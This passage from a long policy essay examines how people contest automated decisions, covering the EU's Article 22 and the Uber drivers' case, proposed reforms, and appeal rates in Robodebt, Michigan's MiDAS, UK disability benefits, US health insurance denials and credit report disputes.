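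A driver can complain to a regulator alone and free of charge, so the case does not prove that people need an organisation behind them. But the league could point to 171 suspensions, which look systematic in a way that one driver's argument about a detour does not. The GDPR lets non-profit bodies complain on people's behalf, and once the league had done so, Uber could not end the matter by reinstating the most persistent driver. The change in Uber's practice also helps drivers who never complained.

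The drivers who brought the case gained much less from it. The decision came about four years after the conduct ended. The fine goes to the state, and a driver who wants compensation for lost income has to claim it separately. The Dutch authority has not published the number of drivers affected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 171 were most of them or a tiny fraction. French drivers had a league willing to help, and we cannot tell from the case how many drivers elsewhere had equally good grounds but no one to take their complaint.

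### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The ban that the Dutch authority enforced may soon become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. At present, when an organisation claims that automation is necessary for a contract, others can object that a human could have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, that objection alone would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary.

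*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed rules to four workplace cases that workers or regulators had won. In one, four Uber drivers had challenged the deactivation of their accounts over suspected fraud. A Dutch appeal court found in 2023 that, for three of them, Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome. The researchers argue that under the proposed rules, Uber could say that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

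The institute is the research arm of the European trade unions, and a court might reject that argument. If a court accepted it, the drivers would still have a right to human intervention under the contract exception, but they would have to ask for it after losing their income. Replacing a ban with a right on request adds the steps at which Felstiner and colleagues expected most grievances to disappear.

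The package could also make it harder for workers to learn that they have something to contest. An employer could resist a worker's request for personal data if it believed the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Six Uber drivers used such requests to find out how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings, and Turki reports that the information they obtained became important to their claims. Workers without a lawyer would find it hardest to word a request that would hold up if the employer refused it.

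The member states seem less keen than the Commission to rewrite Article 22. An early draft of their position appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised draft in May added a statement to the preamble that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament should settle its own in February, Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy proposals, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Until the two sides agree on a text, the present Article 22 applies.

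### Britain, California and Colorado

On 5 February 2026, Britain replaced its ban on significant, solely automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which permit them in most cases if the organisation offers safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use special category data. A decision is solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

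California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. The duties begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare.

| | Starting point | Human involvement that takes a decision outside the rules | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Ban, with exceptions for contract, law and explicit consent | More than a token review | Human intervention, a hearing and a challenge, where the exception is contract or consent |
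| Britain | Permission, with limits on special category data | "Meaningful" involvement | Information, a hearing, human intervention and a challenge, whatever the legal basis |
| California | Permission | Someone who can interpret the output, weighs it with other relevant information and can change the decision | An opt-out or, if the business offers it instead, an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision |

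Britain's right to human intervention, unlike the EU's, also covers decisions authorised by law, so a benefit claimant no longer depends on the safeguards a legislature considered suitable. But nearly everyone in Britain now has to ask for human intervention, and claimants whose Child Benefit was suspended would still first have to overcome HMRC's position that its staff made the suspensions by hand. California's definition of human involvement leaves less room for that argument, since a clerk who consults only the software's output does not meet it. However, California's rules bind only businesses above a certain size, so they do not help someone refused by a state agency.

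Colorado is still drafting rules under its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and it released an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment, explains in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* why people need to be told more than the kind of data behind a refusal. A rejected job applicant has nothing to check if she learns only that the employer considered "employment information", but if she learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, she can look for the missing eight months. Thornhill also proposes protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, which would matter most to people without savings.

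### Who knows about the right

People can use these rights only if they know about them. *SoK* (Kwon, Corren and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 201 studies, news articles and other sources on how data rights work in practice. It cites a large Eurobarometer survey in which the two least-known rights were the right to avoid automated decisions and the right to move one's data to another service. More people knew that they could see their data or have it deleted.

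Awareness also varied with country and internet use. Awareness of rights was highest in the Netherlands, Ireland and Britain, and lowest in Bulgaria, Romania and Greece. Only 7.2% of Europeans who did not use the internet had heard of the GDPR. People who stay offline tend to be older and have less schooling, so their low awareness may partly reflect age and education. Software still makes decisions about their benefits and credit, and a notice in an online account will not reach them.

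Teaching can help people understand the right to avoid automated decisions. In one experiment that Kwon and colleagues cite, 80% of American participants and 64% of British ones had an "extremely clear" understanding of the right after watching a short video about it. But people who have just watched a video are better placed to understand the right than someone who opens a refusal letter months later.

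People also use their rights less than they expect to. Before the GDPR took effect, about 40% of respondents in one study said they would "definitely" use the right to have data deleted. One and two years later, only about 15% had done so. Some companies reported receiving no access requests in a year. Many people never have a reason to delete anything, so these figures alone are not evidence of failure. A survey of the general public also doesn't single out people who have received a significant automated decision. The auditor's survey of people with adverse decisions can reach this group, and it should cover whether they knew they could request a human and how old they were when they left school.

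Kwon and colleagues found that fatigue leads some users to prefer having a tool or a third party exercise their rights for them. The French drivers also went through a third party, the league.

### A second-class right?

The idea behind Article 22 dates back at least to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing decisions that assessed a person's behaviour on automated processing alone. An EU directive of 1995 extended the principle to automated decisions in general, but it was rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented, and scholars came to call it a second-class right. Lazcoz and de Hert argued in 2022 that Article 22 had become one too, although they saw some grounds for optimism. By then the provisions had never been central to a case before the Court of Justice, and few national courts had ruled on them.

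They thought the remedy was to stop relying on individuals. An organisation should have to show that its human reviewers can make a difference, and record how in a data protection impact assessment, the analysis the GDPR requires before risky processing begins. A regulator can check that document without waiting for a customer to complain.

Enforcement since then has answered part of their criticism. The Court of Justice has decided two major cases on automated decisions, and Gore-Langton describes the Uber fine as the second-largest ever under the GDPR. Nobody can call the article unenforceable any more, even if Uber wins its appeal. But the fine punished a company for breaking a ban, after years of work by a regulator and a human rights organisation. It is little evidence of whether a suspended driver who asks for a human this week will get one. There is better evidence that Article 22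 works as a duty on organisations than as a right that individuals exercise, which is close to what Lazcoz and de Hert recommended.

Recruitment will be a harder test, and European data protection authorities plan to take action on it in 2027. Drivers know when an app has locked them out and can find each other, but a job applicant who hears nothing back does not know whether a person or a program rejected her, or who else was rejected.

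## Counting who appeals benefit and health coverage decisions

A rejected job applicant may have nobody to appeal to, but people who lose a welfare payment or are refused coverage by a health insurer usually have a statutory right of appeal. Most uncorrected errors in these fields therefore remain for reasons other than the lack of a right to appeal. Appeals statistics alone cannot show how many errors go uncorrected. In two cases, however, a government later had to undo a whole programme of computer-generated accusations, and the results show roughly how much of the damage appeals had repaired.

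### Robodebt

From 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used software to reclaim welfare payments in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only totals for longer periods. The software spread each total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated any difference from what the person had reported as an overpayment. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work.

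Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law interviewed in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), says the department's data showed stable fortnightly earnings for only 7% of its clients. Robodebt covered payments made as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry by the financial regulator APRA.

Carney counts 794,000 unlawful debts, worth A$1.751 billion, against about 526,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, gives a similar sum but counts only 433,000 people. It adds that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

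The Administrative Appeals Tribunal dealt with about 400 of the debts, or 0.05%, by Carney's figures. Lyons and colleagues described the tribunal's merits review as a model for challenging algorithmic decisions. The true appeal rate was higher, because people had to ask the department for an internal review before they could go to the tribunal, and some will have won or given up at that point. But none of the debts had a lawful basis, so all of them were wrong, and the tribunal cannot have corrected more than one in 2,000.

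Winning at the tribunal helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal found the debts invalid in 220 rulings, and the government appealed none of them. Hearings at the tribunal's first level were private, and an appeal to the second would have made the rulings public. The royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The Australian government avoided unfavourable precedents by not appealing, much as the repeat players Galanter described avoid them by settling the cases likely to set them.

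The government tried something similar in the Federal Court. When a first test case was about to be heard in May 2019, it cancelled the debt, which left the court nothing to decide. In a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, it also cancelled the debt but refused to pay interest on the money it had already taken. Her case therefore continued, and the scheme fell in November 2019. A settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020, The New Daily (2023) reports. The errors were thus corrected in bulk, after a lawsuit the government had nearly avoided.

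Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The department's markers on vulnerable people's files should have exempted them from the scheme or got them more help, but the department applied the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed. This evidence suggests a plausible source of inequality but does not measure it.

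### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse claimants of fraud. Government Technology reported that it ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, on cases going back as far as 2007. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' files and other records, such as employers' wage reports. Some discrepancies arose because employers had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the claimants had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. Robodebt involved much the same mistake. Claimants could respond through a questionnaire whose questions could be read as self-incriminating, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, and the state's penalties for unemployment fraud were the highest in the country.

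The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from a first batch of 22,427 cases, in which reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The agency extended its review after Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the finding and a congressman's demand that the state re-examine all the cases.

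The full results are more useful because they cover people who never appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) counts 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 that claimants had not appealed, so about 7% went to appeal. Staff re-examined all the unappealed cases. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 it had passed to an investigator, about 44,100 wrong findings in total. Appeals therefore corrected at most about 10% of the errors.

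About 70% of the unappealed fraud findings were wrong, so a claimant's failure to appeal was not good evidence of fraud. Most of the reversals in the agency's count were cases where the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. The review cleared these claimants of fraud but did not necessarily cancel the overpayment.

The appeal rate was low partly because of poor notification. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that only 8% of the fraud findings people appealed were upheld. Managers could have taken that as a warning about the software years before the review ended, though a few successful appeals are easy to mistake for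 unusual cases.

The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, and that claimants who sued for the wider harm waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Disability benefit and Universal Credit in Britain

Britain has not re-decided its unappealed benefit refusals in this way, but it publishes figures for several stages of the process. The most complete figures are for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability. Officials at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) make PIP decisions after an assessment, so the decisions are not automated, but the figures still show how many people get through a two-stage appeal.

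In the quarter ending April 2026, 37% of new PIP claims succeeded, down from 43% a year earlier. Among claimants who were assessed, 44% succeeded, according to Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher*. Claimants who disagree with a decision must first ask the DWP for a mandatory reconsideration. Benefits and Work's *PIP planned review numbers double, success rates fall* reports that the DWP registered 65,000 of these requests in the quarter to October 2025. The median reconsideration took 79 days in January 2026, down from 87 in October, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*.

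A claimant can go to an independent tribunal only after the DWP has reconsidered its decision. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* show that, for initial decisions after an assessment, 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal. The share would be higher without people who had already won at reconsideration. In 19% of the appeals, the DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing. The tribunal overturned 3% of all initial decisions.

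The DWP concedes appeals much more often when they challenge its review of an existing award. Between January 2021 and December 2025, it conceded 45% of these appeals before a hearing, although it had already reconsidered every one of the decisions. Claimants who stopped after an unsuccessful reconsideration never found out whether the DWP would have conceded if they had appealed.

Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* gives quarterly figures in which claimants won 64% of PIP appeals at tribunal, far above the 3%. Neither figure is an error rate, though the DWP can quote the 3% to defend its accuracy and a campaigner can quote the 64% to attack it. The 3% is a share of all decisions, including awards that nobody wanted to change, while the 64% is a share of only the cases that people took as far as a tribunal.

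There were 8,714 new tribunal appeals about Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, in the same quarter, compared with 22,394 about PIP. Universal Credit appeals had risen by 35% in a year, and claimants won 48% of them. The lower success rate could mean that the original decisions were better, or that more people with weak cases appealed. Across all benefits, 99,000 cases were waiting for the tribunal.

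### Health coverage in the United States

American insurers can deny coverage before treatment, by rejecting a request for approval (known as prior authorization), or afterwards, by rejecting the bill. Insurers use software for both kinds of denial, but the published figures do not separate automated denials from others.

Private Medicare Advantage plans cover more than half the people in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for those aged 65 and over. In 2024 these plans denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019.

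Appeal rates are much lower for plans sold to individuals on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) found about 85 million denied in-network claims and at least 262,982 appeals.

The next table adds three kinds of post-hospital care. Their figures come from the inspector general of the US health department, as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate.

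| | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | All denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all requests | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Marketplace plans, bills after treatment | 19% | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

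The marketplace rate is not directly comparable with the others. Only 5% of the reasons that marketplace insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity. A quarter were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and providers can often fix these problems by sending a new claim. The insurers' trade group AHIP made a similar point in a statement carried by Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*, adding that "an appeal is always available". A low appeal rate for duplicate bills is no cause for concern. But outsiders cannot tell how many of the 85 million denials were of that kind without knowing which services the insurers denied.

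The evidence for concern is stronger for nursing facilities. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been denied necessary care, and was worried about the 82% of denials that nobody appealed. Appeals corrected about 18% of the errors if the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, and nearly all of the errors if the unappealed denials were all correct. Michigan's experience makes the second possibility hard to believe. The insurers' data cannot show how many unappealed denials were wrong, but re-deciding a random sample of them could.

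Patients lose time even when their appeals succeed. A first refusal delayed care by five or six days on average, and many patients had to pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital.

### Automatic referral in Medicare Advantage

If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its denial on appeal, it must send the case to an independent review entity, so the patient doesn't have to file a second appeal. Marketplace patients have to request outside review themselves. Among insurers reporting at least ten such requests, KFF found that patients made them for only 4% of denials upheld on appeal. Some of the other cases may not have qualified, because the right to outside review covers only certain claims. Even so, few other changes to the appeals process could increase the share of cases reaching an outside human as much as automatic forwarding.

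Automatic referral may also affect how plans treat the first appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 reversal rates for the largest insurers, counting only standard, non-urgent requests. They were 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in the private plans that run Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. Only Medicare Advantage has automatic referral. The inspector general has suggested that plans there read appeals more carefully because an outsider will see any denial they uphold. (The 67% does not show a fall from 2024's 80.7%, which covered all insurers and urgent requests too.)

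A less flattering explanation is that insurers lose little by conceding. When an outside reviewer disagrees with a plan, the plan's public star rating drops. If few patients appeal, an insurer can refuse many requests, give in to those who object and keep the savings from everyone else. Both explanations predict high reversal rates, so the rates alone cannot distinguish them. Referral is also not the only influence, since UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans without it.

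Plans refer a denial to the outside reviewer only after a first appeal, so referral did not help patients whose denials were never appealed, which made up 88.5% of denials in 2024. To reach those patients, plans would also have to send the reviewer some unappealed denials.

### The dispute over nH Predict

Half of the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's study went through naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth. NaviHealth denied 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of the denials that patients appealed. The company is also at the centre of a lawsuit over a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care she will need.

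The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022, aged 91. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026). The complaint alleges that about 90% of the challenged denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The lawsuit bases its widely quoted "90% error rate" on the reversal rate, which assumes that people who appeal are typical. The 0.2% appeal rate is closer to KFF's figure for marketplace plans than to any rate KFF or the inspector general measured in Medicare Advantage.

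UnitedHealth denies that the program decides anything. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services arm, called it a guide to the care a patient may need, in a statement quoted in Becker's' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, and said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Potter, on the other hand, cites internal documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected length. If staff had to meet that target, their involvement may have been nominal even though a human signed each decision. (Potter also describes a suit accusing Cigna's doctors of denying claims at about one a second.)

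The judge ruled that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims but let two contract claims continue, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026). Those claims concern whether software decided coverage, when UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the program's purpose, design and use, though not its source code or data. It postponed deciding whether nH Predict determined coverage.

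In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request a class action and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. These dates may slip, because on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps. The class action matters for equality because it could include patients who never appealed.

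### Low appeal rates and unequal ones

None of the figures so far shows whether poorer, less educated or minority patients and claimants appeal less often than others. An appeal rate of 11.5% could mean 11.5% in every group, or 20% in one half of the membership and 3% in the other. Medicare Advantage insurers report totals for each government contract, so their data cannot show whether rates differ between groups.

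There are a few differences between groups, mostly at steps other than appealing. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% for everyone else. Residents already receive some care where they live, which may explain part of the gap. The inspector general asked Medicare's administrators to investigate. These rates cover the original decisions and don't measure how readily residents appeal.

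Awareness of appeal rights also differs by type of coverage. In KFF's 2023 survey, 58% of people with Medicare knew they had a right to an outside appeal, compared with 45% of those with Medicaid and 34% of those with marketplace plans. Awareness does not simply rise with income, since people with Medicaid, the poorest of the three groups, were more likely to know about this right than people with marketplace plans.

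Appeal rates differ most between insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser works with an affiliated group of doctors and generally runs its own hospitals, so the doctor who would normally write the appeal is part of much the same organisation as the insurer. This may be one reason for the low rate, or Kaiser's doctors may settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

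Medicare's administrators are piloting more detailed data collection from plans and expect to require it from 2027. The inspector general wants them to go further and collect data on each request. They could then link that data to enrolment records, which already show who also has Medicaid, and compare how often poorer and better-off patients appeal.

### Why people do not appeal

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the American public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan offer a way to sort the reasons. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a right exists and how to use it. Compliance costs include forms, documents, travel and fees. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the loss of control that comes with depending on an official. Herd and Moynihan argue that governments often choose to impose these burdens, and that people with little money, education or good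 health find them hardest to bear.

Michigan claimants faced all three when they missed notices, had to fill in the questionnaire and were accused of fraud. These burdens can also make it reasonable to give up. Appealing a $150 medical bill with a one-in-three chance of reversal is worth $50 on average, less than many people would lose by taking a morning off work. PIP is worth far more, but a new claimant receives none of it during the months of reconsideration and may have no savings to live on.

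Statistics rarely record why someone gave up. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied the reasons through interviews. They spoke to members of the Irula, a historically marginalised indigenous community, who were applying for free land deeds near Chennai in southern India, and to people seeking public housing or help with rent near Boston. They also interviewed officials, lawyers and charity workers, for a total of 44 people according to Harvard CRCS's project summary, *Contestability on the Margins*. Humans made all the decisions, but the study aimed to learn what automated systems would have to deal with.

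In India, applicants lost a day's income whenever they travelled to a government office. Officials sometimes asked for bribes or said they had never received an application. Irula coordinators from a local charity told families to keep copies of their applications and had officials sign and date the copies at each follow-up visit. Some women were reluctant to meet officials alone because they felt they could not speak as well as educated people. Others feared retaliation, and residents of one village said their elected leader had moved the village down the list for housing because they had not supported him.

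Applicants in Boston had a formal right to appeal, but some did not want to use it. One woman from El Salvador, who had been refused priority for housing, did not want to "stir up trouble" because she was grateful to be allowed to live in the United States. Her case manager persuaded her to appeal, and she won. She told the interviewers that she still did not understand why the authority had refused her, and that she would not appeal again.

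Her case illustrates the study's main finding, that people need explanations but often cannot act on them alone. Her case manager understood the refusal, and that was enough. Legal vocabulary was another difficulty. A lawyer said that agencies often failed to help tenants with a disability who described their situation without using the phrase "reasonable accommodation", although agencies are not supposed to require particular words. Getting a translation also depended on luck. One official sent a letter translated with Google Translate when she happened to know that an applicant did not speak English.

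Intermediaries helped at almost every step, but they were unevenly available. The Indian coordinators went from door to door and knew which families lacked documents. In Boston, refusal letters listed legal services, but people did not necessarily call them, and most local legal organisations focused on tenants at risk of losing their current homes. Karusala and colleagues recruited many of their applicants through intermediaries, so people with no helper were probably underrepresented. The interviews show how barriers work, but not how common each one is.

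They also suggest some inexpensive improvements. An agency could ask people whether they want an adviser to contact them, instead of printing a telephone number at the bottom of a letter. It could also ask for missing information before refusing anyone, as the Boston authorities had to do when an applicant had a criminal record. But few people replied to Boston's letters, and an official wondered whether they had arrived. AI tools that draft appeals may reduce the effort of filing one, but they would not have changed the mind of a woman who did not appeal because she did not want to bother anyone.

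### Testing free legal help

If intermediaries matter so much, free lawyers should help people win. Comparing people with and without lawyers is not a reliable test of this, because lawyers choose promising cases and determined clients look harder for lawyers. James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak avoided this selection effect with a randomised trial, published as *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012).

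A study with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent clients under supervision, covered about 200 unemployment benefit appeals in Massachusetts. All the claimants had asked the bureau for help, and the study randomly assigned them either to receive an offer of representation or to look for help elsewhere. Roughly three-quarters of the claimants in each group won, with no statistically significant difference. The offer delayed the decision by about two weeks, which left claimants whom the state had refused benefits without them for longer.

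Legal aid practitioners and researchers disputed what this showed. The trial tested an offer of help from one organisation, and many claimants in the comparison group found a representative elsewhere, which would hide some of the benefit of having one. With only 200 cases and a win rate near 75%, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed an improvement from 75% to 83%. The judges in these hearings also question witnesses themselves, which leaves less for a lawyer to do. Representation could make a larger difference in cases where a tenant has to raise the right legal defence unprompted.

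Greiner and Pattanayak's result counts against assuming that representation must help just because represented people win more often. It also fits Galanter's view that skill on one side makes only a marginal difference, at least in hearings where the judge does much of the questioning. Greiner and Pattanayak did not claim that lawyers are useless everywhere.

The trial and the Boston interviews concern different steps, so they conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in the trial already had a case under way and had sought help, so an offer of representation could mainly affect whether the judge corrected the error. The woman from El Salvador needed help to appeal at all. In Michigan, where claimants appealed only 7% of fraud findings and those who did usually won, better representation at hearings could have helped very few people. To find out whether free help narrows the gap in appeals,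 researchers would have to randomly select people from the log of adverse decisions, before any of them had asked for help, and have an adviser call half of them.

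## Counting who appeals credit decisions and property valuations

ProPublica (2026) reported that the credit reports of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, showed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and that her credit score fell by about 85 points. The company managing the loan confirmed that she did not owe it. She disputed the debt twice with the three big American credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and then complained to a federal agency. When she tried again by certified mail, TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the request had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

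Sheppard knew about the error, knew how to appeal and had the documents, so she had passed the steps where most people drop out. Her case failed at the next two steps, where a human is supposed to look at the evidence and correct the error.

### How a dispute travels

Credit bureaus compile their reports from data that lenders and debt collectors send them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, anyone can dispute an entry, which counts here as an appeal. The bureau must then carry out a "reasonable investigation", generally within 30 days, and pass on all relevant information to the company that supplied the entry.

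*Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019) summarises a 2009 study of how the credit bureaus handled disputes, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for low-income Americans. A worker at the bureau or an overseas contractor reduced the consumer's letter to a two- or three-digit code and sent it to the lender through e-OSCAR, a web-based system that the bureaus had created. Four or five codes accounted for more than 80% of use, and the worker added a line or two of text in a minority of cases. The lender, which did not see the letter, compared the form with its own computer records, which had often caused the error. The bureau then adopted whatever the lender replied.

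The bureaus have since changed part of this. Their trade group, CDIA (2022), told a New York hearing that they now scan consumers' documents and share them with lenders, and called the process "sound, efficient, and beneficial". National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) accepts that the bureaus upload the dispute, but says they still send a code and still side with the lender, even against a court judgment or a police report. Scanned documents help only if somebody at the lender opens them. e-OSCAR now also sells lenders and bureaus an interface that lets their software receive and update disputes without anyone logging in. It is unknown how many disputes pass through it with no human involvement.

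TransUnion's staffing suggests that few disputes get much attention. According to ProPublica, it had 171 workers to respond to disputes covering 38 million line items in 2021. If each worked 2,000 hours that year and together they handled every item themselves, they would have had about half a minute per item. One dispute can cover several items. TransUnion says it has since hired more people but would not say how many.

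The system distributes corrections better than it handles the earlier steps. When a lender changes or deletes an account, e-OSCAR sends the update to every bureau the lender reports to, so one successful dispute can correct several reports.

A consumer who loses a dispute with a credit bureau can sue or complain to a federal agency, which sends the complaint back to the same bureau for review. Some federal courts have excused bureaus from resolving disputes that the bureaus can describe as "legal", such as whether a person is liable for a debt. The National Consumer Law Center describes a Florida case in which an identity thief had pleaded guilty, but the bureau and the card lender still refused to remove the entry from the victim's credit report, and the court sided with them.

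### Who disputes

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission published a study in which a nationally representative sample of consumers checked their credit reports. About one in five had a verified error, and one in 20 had an error serious enough to move them into a different credit score tier. In an industry-funded study, only half of one percent of reports changed tier, according to Fox News' *Senator seeks answers from credit rating bureaus on reported VIP lists*. The figures differ partly because the first counts consumers and the second counts reports. Most people have three reports, and an error may appear on only one. The Federal Trade Commission also thought that the industry study's method had probably reduced the number of disputes.

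The best figures on who disputes credit report entries come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises the credit bureaus. Sandler (2021), in *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, used a sample of about five million anonymised records from one bureau. Lenders must flag an account as disputed when a consumer disputes it, and Sandler counted the accounts opened between 2012 and 2019 that were ever flagged.

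| Majority group in the neighbourhood | Auto loans | Student loans | Credit cards | Store cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Black | 2.8% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Asian | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

Flags were also more common among younger people and those with low credit scores. Complaints to the CFPB follow a similar pattern. According to the CFPB's *Consumer complaint submission patterns vary by demographic characteristics of census tract*, neighbourhoods where at least 95% of residents are Black have about twice the complaint rate of those where at most 5% are, and residents of the poorest neighbourhoods submit around 30% more complaints per person than residents of average-income ones.

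So people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods seem to appeal more here. Their credit reports may contain more errors. Lenders may also refuse them more often, and a refusal based on a credit report triggers a notice and a right to a free copy of the report, which is how many people find a mistake. Sandler still found a gap, though a smaller one, after allowing for age, credit score and neighbourhood income.

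The flags could also partly reflect how long lenders take to settle disputes. Sandler's data are quarterly snapshots, so a dispute that a lender settles within a few weeks may never appear. If lenders took longer over disputes from Black neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods would show more flags even if their residents disputed no more often.

The figures on results are much weaker. Credit scores rose by an average of 3 to 13 points after a flag appeared, depending on the loan type. About 40% of disputed student loans disappeared from reports within four years, but many undisputed ones did too, because lenders report student loans inconsistently. Sandler breaks down these results by loan type but not by neighbourhood, so they can't show whether a dispute from a Black neighbourhood is as likely to succeed as one from a white neighbourhood. The accounts had been on people's reports for more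 than two years, on average, before the flag appeared, and in that time an error could have led a lender to refuse someone a mortgage.

### Complaints in 2025 and 2026

People who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and requires an answer. The agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, and 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints were about credit reports or similar consumer reports, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The number of people who complained was smaller, since one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session.

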